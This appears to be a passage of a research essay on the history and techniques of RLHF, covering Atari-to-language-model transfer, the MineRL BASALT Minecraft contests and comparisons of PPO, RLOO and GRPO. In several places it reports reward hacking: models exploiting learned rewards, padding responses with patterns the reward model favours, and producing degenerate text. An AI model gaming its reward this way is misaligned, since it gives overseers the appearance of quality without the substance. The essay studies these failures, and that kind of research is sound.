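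The timing of labelling mattered less for language models than for Atari. Labelling only at the start had failed badly in Atari, but it made no difference for GPT-2's style tasks. For Reddit summaries, people did prefer the model trained with continuous labelling, either 71% or 64% of the time (the GPT-2 paper gives both figures). Three years later, most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. A likely explanation is that a language model starts out competent and stays fairly close to its starting point, so old labels remain relevant for longer. None of the five papers tests this directly.

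The contractors who labeled data for Atari got one or two sentences of instructions, while those for InstructGPT had to pass a screening test and then go through training. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* counts this kind of quality control as part of what Stiennon's team achieved, because it led to better performance than naively training on human ratings would have. This know-how came from the failure with GPT-2 and would have been hard to learn from Atari, where people could mostly see who was winning.

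Pretraining gave both the policy and the reward model a knowledge of language before people labelled any data. The Atari work would have been a poor guide to how much this mattered, since Ibarz and colleagues found no significant gain from pretraining some layers of the reward model. For summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the size of the reward model raised its accuracy by about 1.8%, while doubling the number of comparisons raised it by about 1.1%.

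The 2018 Atari paper trained its agent to imitate people before learning from comparisons, so this supervised stage was not new when language models adopted it. The agent's training objective also kept a term for imitating the expert throughout, which resembles the pretraining term in InstructGPT. The resemblance doesn't show that one inspired the other, since supervised fine-tuning was already standard for language models.

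**The KL penalty.** This did come from outside the Atari work. The GPT-2 team took it from research by Natasha Jaques and colleagues on generating music and dialogue. With the penalty, the best possible policy has a simple form:

p(response) ∝ p_ref(response) · exp(r / b)

For GPT-2's news summaries, b was 0.1. At that value, if one response earns 0.5 more reward than another, the ratio of their probabilities becomes exp(5), or about 148, times what it was in the reference model. A response with zero probability in the reference model keeps zero probability. In the style tasks, the penalty was part of the goal, because people judged only the style and the penalty kept the text coherent. Without the penalty, a model rewarded for positive sentiment wrote things like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

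### Did the simulator work cause the later success?

The same people did much of the work. Four of the GPT-2 paper's eight authors (Tom Brown, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving) had co-written at least one of the Atari papers. Jan Leike worked on both Atari papers and on InstructGPT. Christiano is on four of the five papers, and Filan (2021) notes that he eventually ran OpenAI's language model alignment team. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) gives a single justification for his RLHF work from 2017 to 2020, which covered both the robots and the summaries.

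Researchers have given different accounts of the method's origins. Ouyang and colleagues write that RLHF was originally developed for simple simulated robots and Atari. Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward modelling to earlier work on ranking search results and mention the simulator experiments only as related research. Some work on language also did not build on the games research. By 2018, other researchers were using human feedback as a reward for machine translation. In 2019, while OpenAI was working on GPT-2, Florian Böhm and colleagues independently learned a reward from ratings of 2,500 news summaries and used it to train a summariser.

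Even without the simulator work, someone would probably have combined pretrained language models with learned rewards within a few years. But that work seems to have affected who did it first and how, since the GPT-2 team explicitly followed the 2017 paper in asking people for comparisons.

A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thinks someone else would probably have done RLHF, because John Schulman's team built ChatGPT and Schulman would have tried RLHF or something equally good anyway. But Schulman was the lead author of TRPO and PPO, so even in that case, the person applying reinforcement learning to language models would have learned it by working on simulated robots.

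Participants in the discussion also disagree about whether RLHF mattered much. One side claims that imitation works nearly as well, and the other replies that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The InstructGPT results suggest that both methods mattered. Imitation accounted for a good part of the improvement over GPT-3, but labelers still preferred the model with reward learning to the one without it about three times in four.

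Even if the causal link is real, we can learn little from it about how often methods carry over, since people study this case because it worked. Ibarz and colleagues list about ten other ideas that brought no significant improvement in Atari, and hardly anyone has checked how most of them would do in a language model. The case is also less general because the Atari and language-model papers share authors. A different team with the same written recipe but no experience of making it work might have given up after the summariser started copying.

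### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, a reward model trained on human comparisons was one of several sources of reward. Another was AI feedback, in which a model makes the comparisons instead of people. In *Constitutional AI* (Anthropic, 2022), a language model picks which of two responses better fits a written principle. These choices then train a reward model in the same way as human ones.

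A rubric is a list of criteria for judging the response to a particular prompt. For a health question, it might give 5 points for telling the person to see a doctor urgently, 3 for asking about other medicines and 2 for using plain language. A response that urges the person to see a doctor and uses plain language, but doesn't ask about other medicines, earns 7 out of 10. A language model usually does the scoring. Rubrics bring back absolute scores, which the earlier teams had found unreliable, but people and models disagree less about whether a response mentions a doctor than about what overall score it deserves.

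Developers combine these sources according to what they can check. DeepSeek trained its R1 model (2025) with automatic checks for mathematics and code, and with learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit them with longer training. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes fixed rules for some tasks, a language model that marks responses against a reference answer for others, and a reward model trained on human preferences where there is no reference answer. For open-ended tasks, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025) compared pairs of its own responses using rubrics.

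The companies with the strongest models publish few details of how they combine rewards, so it is hard to say how much of their training in 2026 still depends on people comparing two responses.

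## The Minecraft competitions on fuzzy tasks

The Atari and robot experiments mostly used tasks that already had a score, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to judge its performance. Results on such tasks are easy to measure, but an agent can do well on them without learning much from the feedback. In 2021 and 2022, a group that included Rohin Shah of DeepMind ran two Minecraft contests, called MineRL BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks), on tasks that had no score.

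### Why not Atari or simulated robots

Shah and colleagues objected to Atari because curiosity alone is often enough to score well there. An agent rewarded only for reaching unfamiliar screens has to play well, because dying sends it back to opening screens it has already seen.

Hopper, the hopping robot that did fairly well on an unchanging reward, has episodes that end when it falls over. It received log 2, or about 0.69, at each step, so staying up for 500 steps earned ten times as much as staying up for 50, whatever else it did. Staying up usually goes with a high true score, which is how Hopper reached about 1,000, a third of an expert's score.

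Someone testing a feedback method on these tasks could mistakenly credit the feedback with something the agent learned from the restarts. This is less of a worry for Christiano and colleagues' results because they hid the restarts.

Minecraft provides far fewer clues about the intended task. Nothing happens to a player who ignores caves or builds an ugly house, and people play the game with all sorts of goals. The organisers also chose tasks that depend on concepts a program can't easily detect, such as the style of a village. They hoped this would favour methods that also work on real problems. Using Minecraft makes it harder for a method to succeed by accident, but it doesn't guarantee that the same methods will do best elsewhere.

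### Tasks, judging and limits

| Task | What the agent must do | Time limit in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Find a natural cave without digging down to one | 3 minutes |
| MakeWaterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it | 5 minutes |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Build a pen next to a village house and get at least two animals of one kind into it | 5 minutes |
| BuildVillageHouse | Build a house in the village's style and show it off, without harming the village | 12 minutes |

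Entrants got the task descriptions, a set of human demonstrations and a baseline agent trained on those demonstrations by behavioural cloning. They could use almost any method. The main restriction was that they could not extract extra information from the simulator, such as whether the player is in a village, because nobody can query the real world that way.

To compare two agents, the organisers ran both in the same Minecraft world and showed the two videos to a person, who chose the agent that had done the task better. A rating system called TrueSkill turned these choices into scores. It works much like Elo ratings in chess, but it also tracks how uncertain each rating is. The organisers then put the four tasks on a common scale:

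score = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

Here x is an agent's rating on a task, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the agents' ratings on it. The minimum of 1 matters when every agent fails in much the same way. Without it, if σ were 0.2, an agent 0.2 above the mean would get a full point for a trivial difference. An agent's overall score is its average across the four tasks. Scores depend on who else entered, so scores from 2021 and 2022 are not comparable.

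The organisers retrained the leading entries from the teams' code, with up to four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback across all four tasks. In 2022 the machine had 12 processor cores and one NVIDIA K80, already an old GPU. These limits made cheating harder and kept the contest open to people without much money. Training the 2021 baseline took only a couple of hours on one GPU, according to VentureBeat's *BASALT Minecraft competition aims to advance reinforcement learning*.

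### 2021: a state machine and an unused reward model

Ten teams entered agents for all four tasks in 2021. KAIROS (0.67), obsidian (0.61) and NotYourRL (0.55) finished well ahead of the rest, and the cloning baseline scored −0.21. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) warn in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that another round of judging might have ranked these three teams differently.

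KAIROS combined learning with a hand-written state machine, a program that decides which behaviour to use next. A neural network sorted each frame into one of twelve classes, such as caves, mountains or water. The team trained this network on about 82,000 human-labelled images. Labelling them at one image per second would take about 23 hours, but the ten-hour limit applied only to feedback given during training. A second network, trained to imitate the movements in the demonstrations, walked the agent to a good spot. Scripts controlled most of the agent's other behaviour. In the cave task, for example, the agent threw a snowball to end the episode once the first network classified the frame as a cave with high confidence.

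This design won because of one task, the waterfall, where KAIROS scored 2.81. On the other three tasks, KAIROS averaged about −0.05, while obsidian averaged 0.74. Obsidian used the same imitation algorithm, IQ-Learn, for every task, with no extra labels. Its policy also had a memory, which helped the agent stay near its waterfall after making it. A general method was already competitive with the scripts in 2021, though it learned from demonstrations rather than comparisons.

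NotYourRL came closest to testing the methods from Atari. It followed Ibarz and colleagues in starting from demonstrations and then learning a reward from preferences between clips. The team ran short of time, so it replaced human judges with three rules: clips of humans always ranked above clips of the agent, clips of the agent always ranked above clips of random play, and later clips from an episode ranked above earlier ones.

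The reward model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training on its reward didn't visibly improve the agent, so the team left it out and submitted the policy trained by imitation alone. The team attributed this to good and bad clips that were easy to tell apart but didn't contain enough information about the task. For instance, a person probably moves the camera more smoothly than a half-trained agent, and a network could use that difference without learning to recognize a waterfall. High accuracy on easy comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will be useful for training.

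None of the top teams in the first contest used feedback from people during training, so the contest revealed little about learning from human comparisons, which language-model researchers were already relying on. It did show how hard it is to develop a method for a fuzzy goal without a way to measure progress. Entrants could see a public leaderboard, but it had too few votes to be reliable, and the final ranking was completely different.

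### VPT, a pretrained model for Minecraft

For the second contest, the organisers gave entrants VPT, a policy that could already move around the game world. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) built it at OpenAI and described it in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*. The web has a huge amount of Minecraft video, but the videos don't show which keys the player pressed, so a policy can't imitate them directly.

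The team's solution had four steps:

1. Contractors played Minecraft while the team recorded their screens, keys and mouse movements. The best version used 1,962 hours of these recordings.
2. The team trained a network to work out which action a player took at each frame. This network, called an inverse dynamics model, sees the frames after the action as well as those before it. If a block appears in front of the player, the player must have just placed it. The network got 90.6% of key presses right.
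3. The team collected about 270,000 hours of video from the web, filtered it down to about 70,000 clean hours, and used the network to fill in the missing actions.
4. It then trained a policy with half a billion parameters to predict these actions from past frames only. This took about nine days on 720 GPUs.

The second step works because recognising an action from its effects is much easier than guessing what a player will do next. The inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data as a policy that learned to imitate players directly. Later tests suggested that 100 hours of recordings, costing about $2,000, would have been nearly enough.

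Like a pretrained language model, VPT learned general behaviour by predicting what people do, without instructions for any particular task. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) notes that the VPT policy takes in only 128 past frames, or 6.4 seconds. That is very little for a task in which the agent has to remember whether it has already built the waterfall.

### 2022: scripts win again

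NeurIPS's *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Fine-tuning from Human Feedback* states that the organisers of the second contest expected entrants to fine-tune the pretrained models. Participation grew from 37 teams to 63. The organisers recruited 65 judges through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and kept 3,049 of their comparisons after removing low-quality answers. The table shows some of the scores that Milani and colleagues report.

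| Agent | Average | House | Animal pen | Waterfall | Cave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.43 | 2.34 | 2.46 | 2.42 | 2.52 |
| Human 1 | 2.17 | 2.28 | 2.52 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 1.11 | 0.28 | 1.21 | 0.31 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.10 | 0.56 |
| voggite | 0.06 | −0.18 | −0.20 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.32 | −0.42 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.43 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.36 | −0.41 | −0.32 | −0.35 |
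| KABasalt | −0.38 | −0.31 | −0.41 | −0.23 | −0.57 |
| Random actions | −1.35 | −1.16 | −1.14 | −1.29 | −1.80 |

GoUp's team noticed that in every task, the agent walks around until it finds a target and then does something there. They used a fine-tuned VPT model for the walking. To detect targets, they labelled about 26,000 images from the demonstrations and trained separate networks to recognise caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. Scripts then controlled what the agent did at the target. To build a house, for example, the agent ran fixed sequences of actions for pillars, walls and doors, and used the lines in the image to keep facing the right way.

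The next two teams stayed closer to imitation. UniTeam's agent searched the demonstrations for the moment most similar to its own situation and copied what the person did next. It searched again when the two situations differed too much, or after 128 steps. Voggite gave more weight to rare but important actions, such as pouring the water, because a policy trained to predict every action equally well can neglect them. The 2021 baseline had this fault, and walked up to existing waterfalls but typically didn't make any. Voggite also hand-coded some changes of behaviour, such as climbing down the mountain after using the bucket.

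KAIROS shared several members with the previous year's winners, but it dropped that team's state machine and built what the organisers had asked for. Its agent played the tasks during training, people compared videos of its attempts, and a reward model attached to VPT learned from their choices through the Bradley–Terry formula. The policy then learned from both this reward and the demonstrations. It was penalised for failing to predict the demonstrators' actions and, through a KL penalty, for changing too much from one round of training to the next. KAIROS's average score was slightly below the baseline's.

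KABasalt planned to imitate the demonstrations first and then train on a reward model learned from preferences, much as OpenAI had done with summaries. The team spent much of its effort making VPT run with standard reinforcement learning software, which had a different interface, and was still developing the method after the contest. The advisers gave research prizes to UniTeam and to both preference-learning teams, despite the latter two's low scores.

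### Were hand-written rules enough?

Before the first contest, one of the organisers predicted that hand-written rules wouldn't be enough for these tasks unless somebody put in a great deal of effort, in which case it should be quicker to build a system that learns. A sceptic replied that hand-written rules might well solve such simple tasks, but that those rules would be useless on harder ones.

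If "enough" means winning the contest, the prediction was wrong. An entry with a lot of scripting came first in both years, and in 2022 GoUp beat every other team on three of the four tasks. The prediction's exception doesn't make it right. GoUp put in a lot of effort, but other teams spent the same four months on systems that learned more of the task, and they did worse.

If "enough" means doing the tasks well, the prediction was correct, because GoUp's average was closer to the baseline's than to either human's. GoUp's scripts also relied on networks trained on human labels to recognise caves or flat ground, so it was not a test of hand-written rules alone.

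The judges' detailed answers give a better idea of what the scripts could do. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) includes their answers to specific questions as well as their choices of overall winner. GoUp made waterfalls at a rate closer to the human players', but it did poorly on every other question about the task, including the choice of location and the quality of the picture. Pouring water is easy to specify in a script, but a script doesn't help much with the fuzzy part of the task, which was making the scene beautiful. On the cave task, the agent searched in sensible places but often failed to find a cave, and Milani and colleagues suspect the learned detector was at fault.

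### Did preference learning fail or was the test too small?

Three prominent entries in two years tried to learn a reward from preferences, and none clearly improved on imitation. One possible explanation is that the method doesn't suit these tasks. A five-minute attempt contains 6,000 actions, and a single judgment at the end doesn't show which ones mattered. Judging short clips avoids that problem, but two seconds of walking across a field reveal little about whether the agent will find a cave.

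The other reading is that these were not fair tests of learning from human feedback. NotYourRL's labels came from rules instead of people. KABasalt had trouble getting its software to work. KAIROS did use human comparisons, but it also changed several other things, and nobody reported how its agent would have done without the comparisons. KAIROS's average rating was only 0.04 below the baseline's, which is probably noise. In 2021 the typical uncertainty of a rating on one task was about 0.7, and averaging over four tasks would reduce this only to about 0.35.

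The ten-hour budget was also very small. The judges in 2022 spent 273 hours on 3,049 comparisons, or a little over five minutes each, partly because they also answered detailed questions and explained their choices. At that rate, ten hours would yield about 110 comparisons for all four tasks. Faster judgments of short clips could raise this to several thousand, but Stiennon and colleagues used roughly 65,000 for summaries alone.

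Computing power may have been an even tighter limit. Baker and colleagues used about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes to fine-tune VPT with reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe, and they had a scripted reward, so they didn't have to learn one from people. One copy of Minecraft running at normal speed can run 576 such episodes in four days. Twelve copies, one for each processor core in the contest machine, could run about 6,900, or about half a percent of that number. A diamond pickaxe is a harder goal than a waterfall, so this comparison exaggerates the shortage, but probably not by a factor of 200.

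The second reading has more support, because each of the three entries had an obvious handicap. Even so, the contests show that on a small budget of ten hours of feedback and one old GPU, teams did better with scripts and careful imitation than with preference learning. A good test of the first reading would start several agents from VPT and give each the same number of hours of human time, with some getting only demonstrations and others a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons. If the mixture still didn't help as the budget grew, that would be real evidence against preference learning on these tasks.

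### What the contests suggest about language models

Neither contest tested a method on a language model, so finding out whether the results carry over means comparing them with experiments that other people ran for other purposes.

In 2022, results from the two settings seemed to conflict. People preferred the largest InstructGPT to a model trained only by imitation about 73% of the time. In Minecraft, adding preferences to imitation brought no clear benefit, and hand-written scripts won. A researcher who used the BASALT leaderboard to decide how to fine-tune a language model would have focused on imitation and scripts and missed a large improvement.

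Minecraft may still be a useful guide in some cases. Both projects started from a pretrained policy, which removes one of the usual differences between games and language models. But OpenAI had far more feedback and compute, and its model could finish a response in far fewer steps than a Minecraft agent needs to build a pen. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. A method may not carry over easily even between games. In the contest, NotYourRL used a recipe that had worked in Atari with mostly artificial labels, but got no visible benefit from its reward model in Minecraft.

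### The benchmark after 2022

Milani and colleagues turned the contest into a benchmark, *BEDD*, that researchers could use at any time. The dataset contains 13,928 videos of people doing the four tasks, about 361 hours in total, with the player's actions recorded at every frame. It also includes the 3,049 comparisons between 17 agents, so a new method can be added to the existing ranking without judging all the old agents again. The rules require agents to work from the screen image alone, and people must judge the final results.

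For quicker checks during development, the paper suggests tracking simple numbers such as how often the agent moves or places a block. It warns against training on them because agents could easily exploit them. The judges' written explanations are a poor shortcut for comparing agents. An automatic program rated 63% of the explanations as positive in comparisons involving the random agent and 65% in those involving the cloning baseline, although the two agents' scores were a full point apart.

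Researchers were still using the tasks in 2026. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe Mirror, an agent that learns from video without records of the player's actions. It uses a video model with 14 billion parameters, trained on 2,946 hours of Minecraft and then on the BASALT demonstrations. Given what the agent has just seen, this model generates the next few frames of a successful attempt. A second network, which starts out random, predicts which action would produce those frames. The agent tries the action and trains the second network on what actually happens.

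Random noise in the actions keeps the agent from getting stuck. If it can't yet pour water, the video model keeps showing water coming out of the bucket until the agent happens to press the right button. The second network can then learn from that success. The BASALT organisers had sketched a related idea in 2021, in which a model would learn from YouTube videos and captions to predict the next frame, and a policy would learn to make the prediction come true.

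After five hours of play, Mirror outperformed every method in the comparison that didn't use hand-crafted heuristics, including KAIROS, UniTeam and several newer Minecraft agents. Ryu and colleagues believe it is the first agent to succeed at the waterfall task through learned behaviour alone. If so, when judges compared KAIROS with the cloning baseline on that task in 2022, both agents had failed. But obsidian's agent apparently learned to make waterfalls by imitation in 2021 with a simplified set of actions, so the claim may be true only for the full keyboard and mouse controls.

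Ryu and colleagues measured how often each agent succeeded, whereas the benchmark's rules ask people to judge which attempt was better. Success rates are less informative about qualities such as the beauty of a waterfall. Mirror also used a far larger model than contestants could have trained on the contest machine. It learned what to do from demonstration videos, without comparisons or a reward model, so its success doesn't show whether preference learning would work on these tasks with a larger budget.

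## Reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained model

InstructGPT and the VPT-based Minecraft agents started from a pretrained policy, but researchers designed most reinforcement learning algorithms for agents that start from random networks. The argument for transfer assumed that good methods depend only on the form of the problem. PPO, which OpenAI's language-model teams adopted, is a good test of this assumption because it includes parts meant to fix a problem that a pretrained policy may not have.

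### Policy gradients

Policy gradient methods turn the basic idea of reinforcement learning, making actions that went well more likely, into a formula. For one action, the update is proportional to

A · ∇ log p(action)

Here ∇ log p(action) is the change to the network's weights that raises the action's probability fastest. A, the advantage, is how much better the outcome was than expected. A positive advantage makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

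The simplest version is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It calculates the advantage as the total reward minus a baseline, which can be any number that doesn't depend on the action. Suppose two responses get rewards of 101 and 99. Without a baseline, the update pushes both up by nearly the same amount, so the policy needs many samples to learn which is better. With a baseline of 100, the advantages are +1 and −1. The baseline doesn't change the average update, but it makes the updates much less noisy.

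This noise is the variance of the gradient. It tends to be high in games because the total reward also depends on luck and on the agent's later actions, so an agent can make an excellent move and still lose.

### What PPO adds

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to use each batch of experience for several updates. They found that doing this with a plain policy gradient often caused "destructively large policy updates". In a simulator, one bad update can lead to more because the policy collects its own data. For example, a robot that has just learned to fall over will mostly gather experience of falling over.

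PPO limits how much an update can gain by changing the policy. Let ρ be the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where the clip function cuts off ρ at the two limits. With ε = 0.2, take an action that had a probability of 10% and turned out well. Raising its probability to 12% improves the objective, but going further gains nothing. If the action turned out badly, there is nothing to gain from going below 8%. The minimum is there for updates that go the wrong way. Those still count in full, so later steps can undo them.

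*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to a trust region that takes little computation. A trust region is an explicit limit on the size of each policy change. Clipping measures change from the policy that collected the latest batch, so it does not limit how far the policy can drift over many batches, whereas the KL penalty used in RLHF for language models measures distance from a fixed starting model.

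PPO also usually trains a second network, the value function or critic, to predict how much reward is still to come from a given state. If V is that prediction, the advantage of a single step is

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

This removes the noise from later events, but the estimate is wrong whenever V is wrong. A setting called λ controls the trade-off. At λ = 0 the advantage is just δ, and at λ = 1 it is the reward the agent actually went on to collect, minus V.

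Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of each version. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, while the version with no limit on updates scored −0.39, mostly because it did very badly on one task, a running robot called HalfCheetah. Penalising large updates with a KL term scored between 0.62 and 0.74, so having some limit mattered more than which kind. On 49 Atari games, PPO learned fastest in 30, but an older algorithm, ACER, had the higher final score in 28.

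### The case for going back to REINFORCE

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that fine-tuning a language model doesn't have the problem of high-variance updates that PPO was built to solve. They found that after the first token of a response, a Llama model already trained to imitate good dialogue put about 60% of the probability on a single token and over 90% on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of about 32,000. Such a policy writes mostly sensible text, so they expect its updates to be fairly consistent. A value function reduces variance but introduces bias, which is a bad trade if the variance is already low.

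With 16 options at each of 48 positions, there are still about 6 × 10⁵⁷ possible summaries, but the argument only requires that a few samples be good enough to learn from. Ahmadian and colleagues' evidence for low variance is indirect. It comes from how concentrated the probabilities are and from what happened when they removed parts of PPO.

They also argue for the bandit treatment, in which a whole response counts as one action, because the reward model only scores finished responses. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so treating the response as one action gives every token the same advantage. This removes the need for a value function to predict the value of partial responses. PPO may need to keep that function in memory along with the policy, the reference model and the reward model.

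REINFORCE still needs a baseline. Ahmadian and colleagues favour REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. Suppose four responses earn rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The response that earned 6 has a baseline of (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2, so its advantage is 4. The response that earned 3 has an advantage of 0, because the other three also average 3.

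The team fine-tuned the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia on Reddit summaries collected by Stiennon and colleagues, which include about 93,000 human comparisons, and on dialogues from Anthropic, which include about 112,000. They also trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama on the dialogues. GPT-4 then compared the models' responses to 1,000 test prompts with reference responses from the datasets. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the models' responses.

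| Method | How it works | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Each token is an action; value function and clipping | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Plain policy gradient | Each token is an action; learned baseline, no clipping | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE | The response is one action; baseline is a running average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, 2 samples | The response is one action; baseline is the other sample | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
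| RLOO, 4 samples | The response is one action; baseline is the average of the other three | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

The plain policy gradient beat PPO by between 2.8 and 20.3 points. Treating the response as one action added only 0.3 to 3 points more, so the evidence that this simplification does no harm is stronger than the evidence that it helps. RLOO improved on REINFORCE by a larger margin, though it has to generate extra responses for each prompt. Two responses per prompt did better than four on one of the three tests, which suggests that differences of a few points may not mean much.

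Ahmadian and colleagues also changed one part of PPO at a time on the Llama dialogues. Reward was higher the closer λ was to 1, which means the less training relied on the value function's predictions. Turning off clipping did not hurt performance and may have improved it slightly. Across all the datasets and models, clipping had affected less than 5% of the loss in each batch.

Pretraining isn't the only reason for that last figure. The team took only two gradient steps on each batch, whereas PPO's designers made several passes over the same data. Small steps on fresh data rarely move a policy far enough to trigger clipping, whatever the policy started from. The ablation shows that this way of fine-tuning didn't need clipping, but a team that took more steps on each batch might need it.

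### How good was the PPO baseline?

PPO's score of 32% on the Llama dialogues looks suspiciously low. Its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 47 for REINFORCE and about 60 for RLOO. Such short, poor responses may mean PPO was badly tuned. The team tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO.

PPO has done better in other comparisons. In Ahmadian and colleagues' dialogue tests, it lost badly to direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips reinforcement learning. But PPO had come first among the training methods in *AlpacaFarm*, and it beat DPO in *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024), which trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with each method. PPO scored 19.5 to DPO's 17.4 on one benchmark of chat responses and 16.2 to 13.2 on another, with scores adjusted for length or style. RLOO may still be better than a well-tuned PPO, but probably by less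 than 32 points.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou et al., 2023) describes in detail what tuning PPO involves. With a standard implementation, the reward rose throughout training and the training loss looked normal, but evaluations by people and GPT-4 showed no matching improvement. The model had learned to write longer and longer responses using a few patterns that the reward model scored highly.

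The team tried many fixes and combined the best into a version called PPO-max. It rescales rewards and limits extreme ones, penalises distance from the starting model, and trains the value function before it begins changing the policy. Training stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts designed to test harmlessness, people preferred the trained model's responses 62% of the time and the starting model's 5%. For helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%.

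PPO's limit on the size of each update was designed to prevent a different kind of collapse. A model can still get much worse through many small updates, and the KL penalty was critical because it limits how far the model moves in total from its starting point. Ahmadian and colleagues also call this penalty crucial and kept it in their own training, so the two papers agree on this point. They disagree about the value function, but Zheng and colleagues didn't compare PPO-max with REINFORCE or RLOO, and they say they aimed for stability more than for the best final performance.

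They also found that results from simulators did not reliably predict which techniques would help a language model. Dividing rewards by their running standard deviation had helped in earlier simulator research but made little difference here. Clipping extreme rewards had a poor reputation in simulator research, yet it kept the language model stable for longer.

The starting policy mattered a great deal. When Zheng and colleagues skipped the supervised stage and applied PPO directly to a pretrained model, with a learned reward model scoring its chat responses, the model's language got much worse. This result may depend on the reward, since DeepSeek later trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, without a supervised stage by using automatic checks on its answers. R1-Zero became good at mathematics, although its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages.

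### Does each token need its own reward?

Zhong and colleagues answer Ahmadian's team directly. They agree that PPO fits badly with a single reward at the end, but they would rather change the reward than the algorithm. Their method first trains a model with DPO, then rewards each token according to how much more likely that model makes it than the reference model does:

reward for a token = β · log(p_DPO / p_ref)

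If the DPO model gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the reference model gives it 0.1, the log ratio is about 1.1, and multiplying this by β gives the token's reward. PPO then trains the policy on these token rewards, plus an ordinary reward for the whole response at the end. This method scored 27.0 and 20.3 on the benchmarks, compared with 19.5 and 16.2 for standard PPO. It also matched standard PPO's performance with an eighth of the data.

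They support this with a proof about searching for the best response. If a response has three positions and two possible tokens at each, there are eight possible responses. With one reward per response, a search may have to try all eight. With a reward for each token, it can rule out every response that begins with a bad choice, and in their example it needs at most four tries. The gap can be enormous for longer texts. But this search starts with no information about which responses are good, and Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a pretrained policy starts with a lot of that information.

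The experiment is stronger evidence than the proof because it did start from a fine-tuned model. It shows that PPO can make good use of information about individual tokens when that information is available. However, the new rewards also changed the policy's objective, so the improvement may not all come from assigning credit to the right tokens. The experiment also doesn't contradict Ahmadian and colleagues' results, which were about rewards that arrive only at the end of a response.

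### GRPO and the return of clipping

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024 and which has been used to train reasoning models, drops PPO's value function but keeps its clip. Like RLOO, it compares several responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3 and the population standard deviation is 1.87, so the response with a reward of 6 gets an advantage of 1.60.

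| Reward | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO advantage | −2.67 | −1.33 | 0 | 4 |
| GRPO advantage | −1.07 | −0.53 | 0 | 1.60 |

Within one prompt, the two rows differ only by a constant factor, but the difference matters across prompts. If the rewards had been 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 and 1.06, the last response's RLOO advantage would shrink to 0.04, but its GRPO advantage would still be 1.60. With a learned reward model, a gap that small could easily be noise, and GRPO would give it as much weight as a large one. With a pass-or-fail check, the gap always reflects a real difference between right and wrong answers. If one answer in 16 is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1.73 for one in 4, so rare successes on hard problems have more influence. RLOO gives the correct answer an advantage of 1 in both cases.

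DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, using both automatic checks and learned preference rewards. Alibaba used GRPO for reasoning in Qwen3, and Moonshot AI also used the average reward of a group of responses as the baseline for Kimi K2. These published recipes do not use a value function for either kind of reward.

The case for clipping is stronger in off-policy training, where the model learns from responses generated by an older version of the policy, than it was in *Back to Basics*. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) returned to a REINFORCE-style update but applied it off-policy, which gets more use out of responses that took a lot of compute to generate. Each old sample then needs a weight, equal to its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. Without a limit such as clipping,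 a few samples with very large weights can dominate the update.

Zhang and colleagues clip these weights and report that this makes training much more stable. On problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, their method scored up to 6 points higher than DAPO, a rival algorithm. They also found that GRPO's KL penalty mistakenly leaves out the weight, so GRPO's update doesn't quite follow its objective when the data are old.

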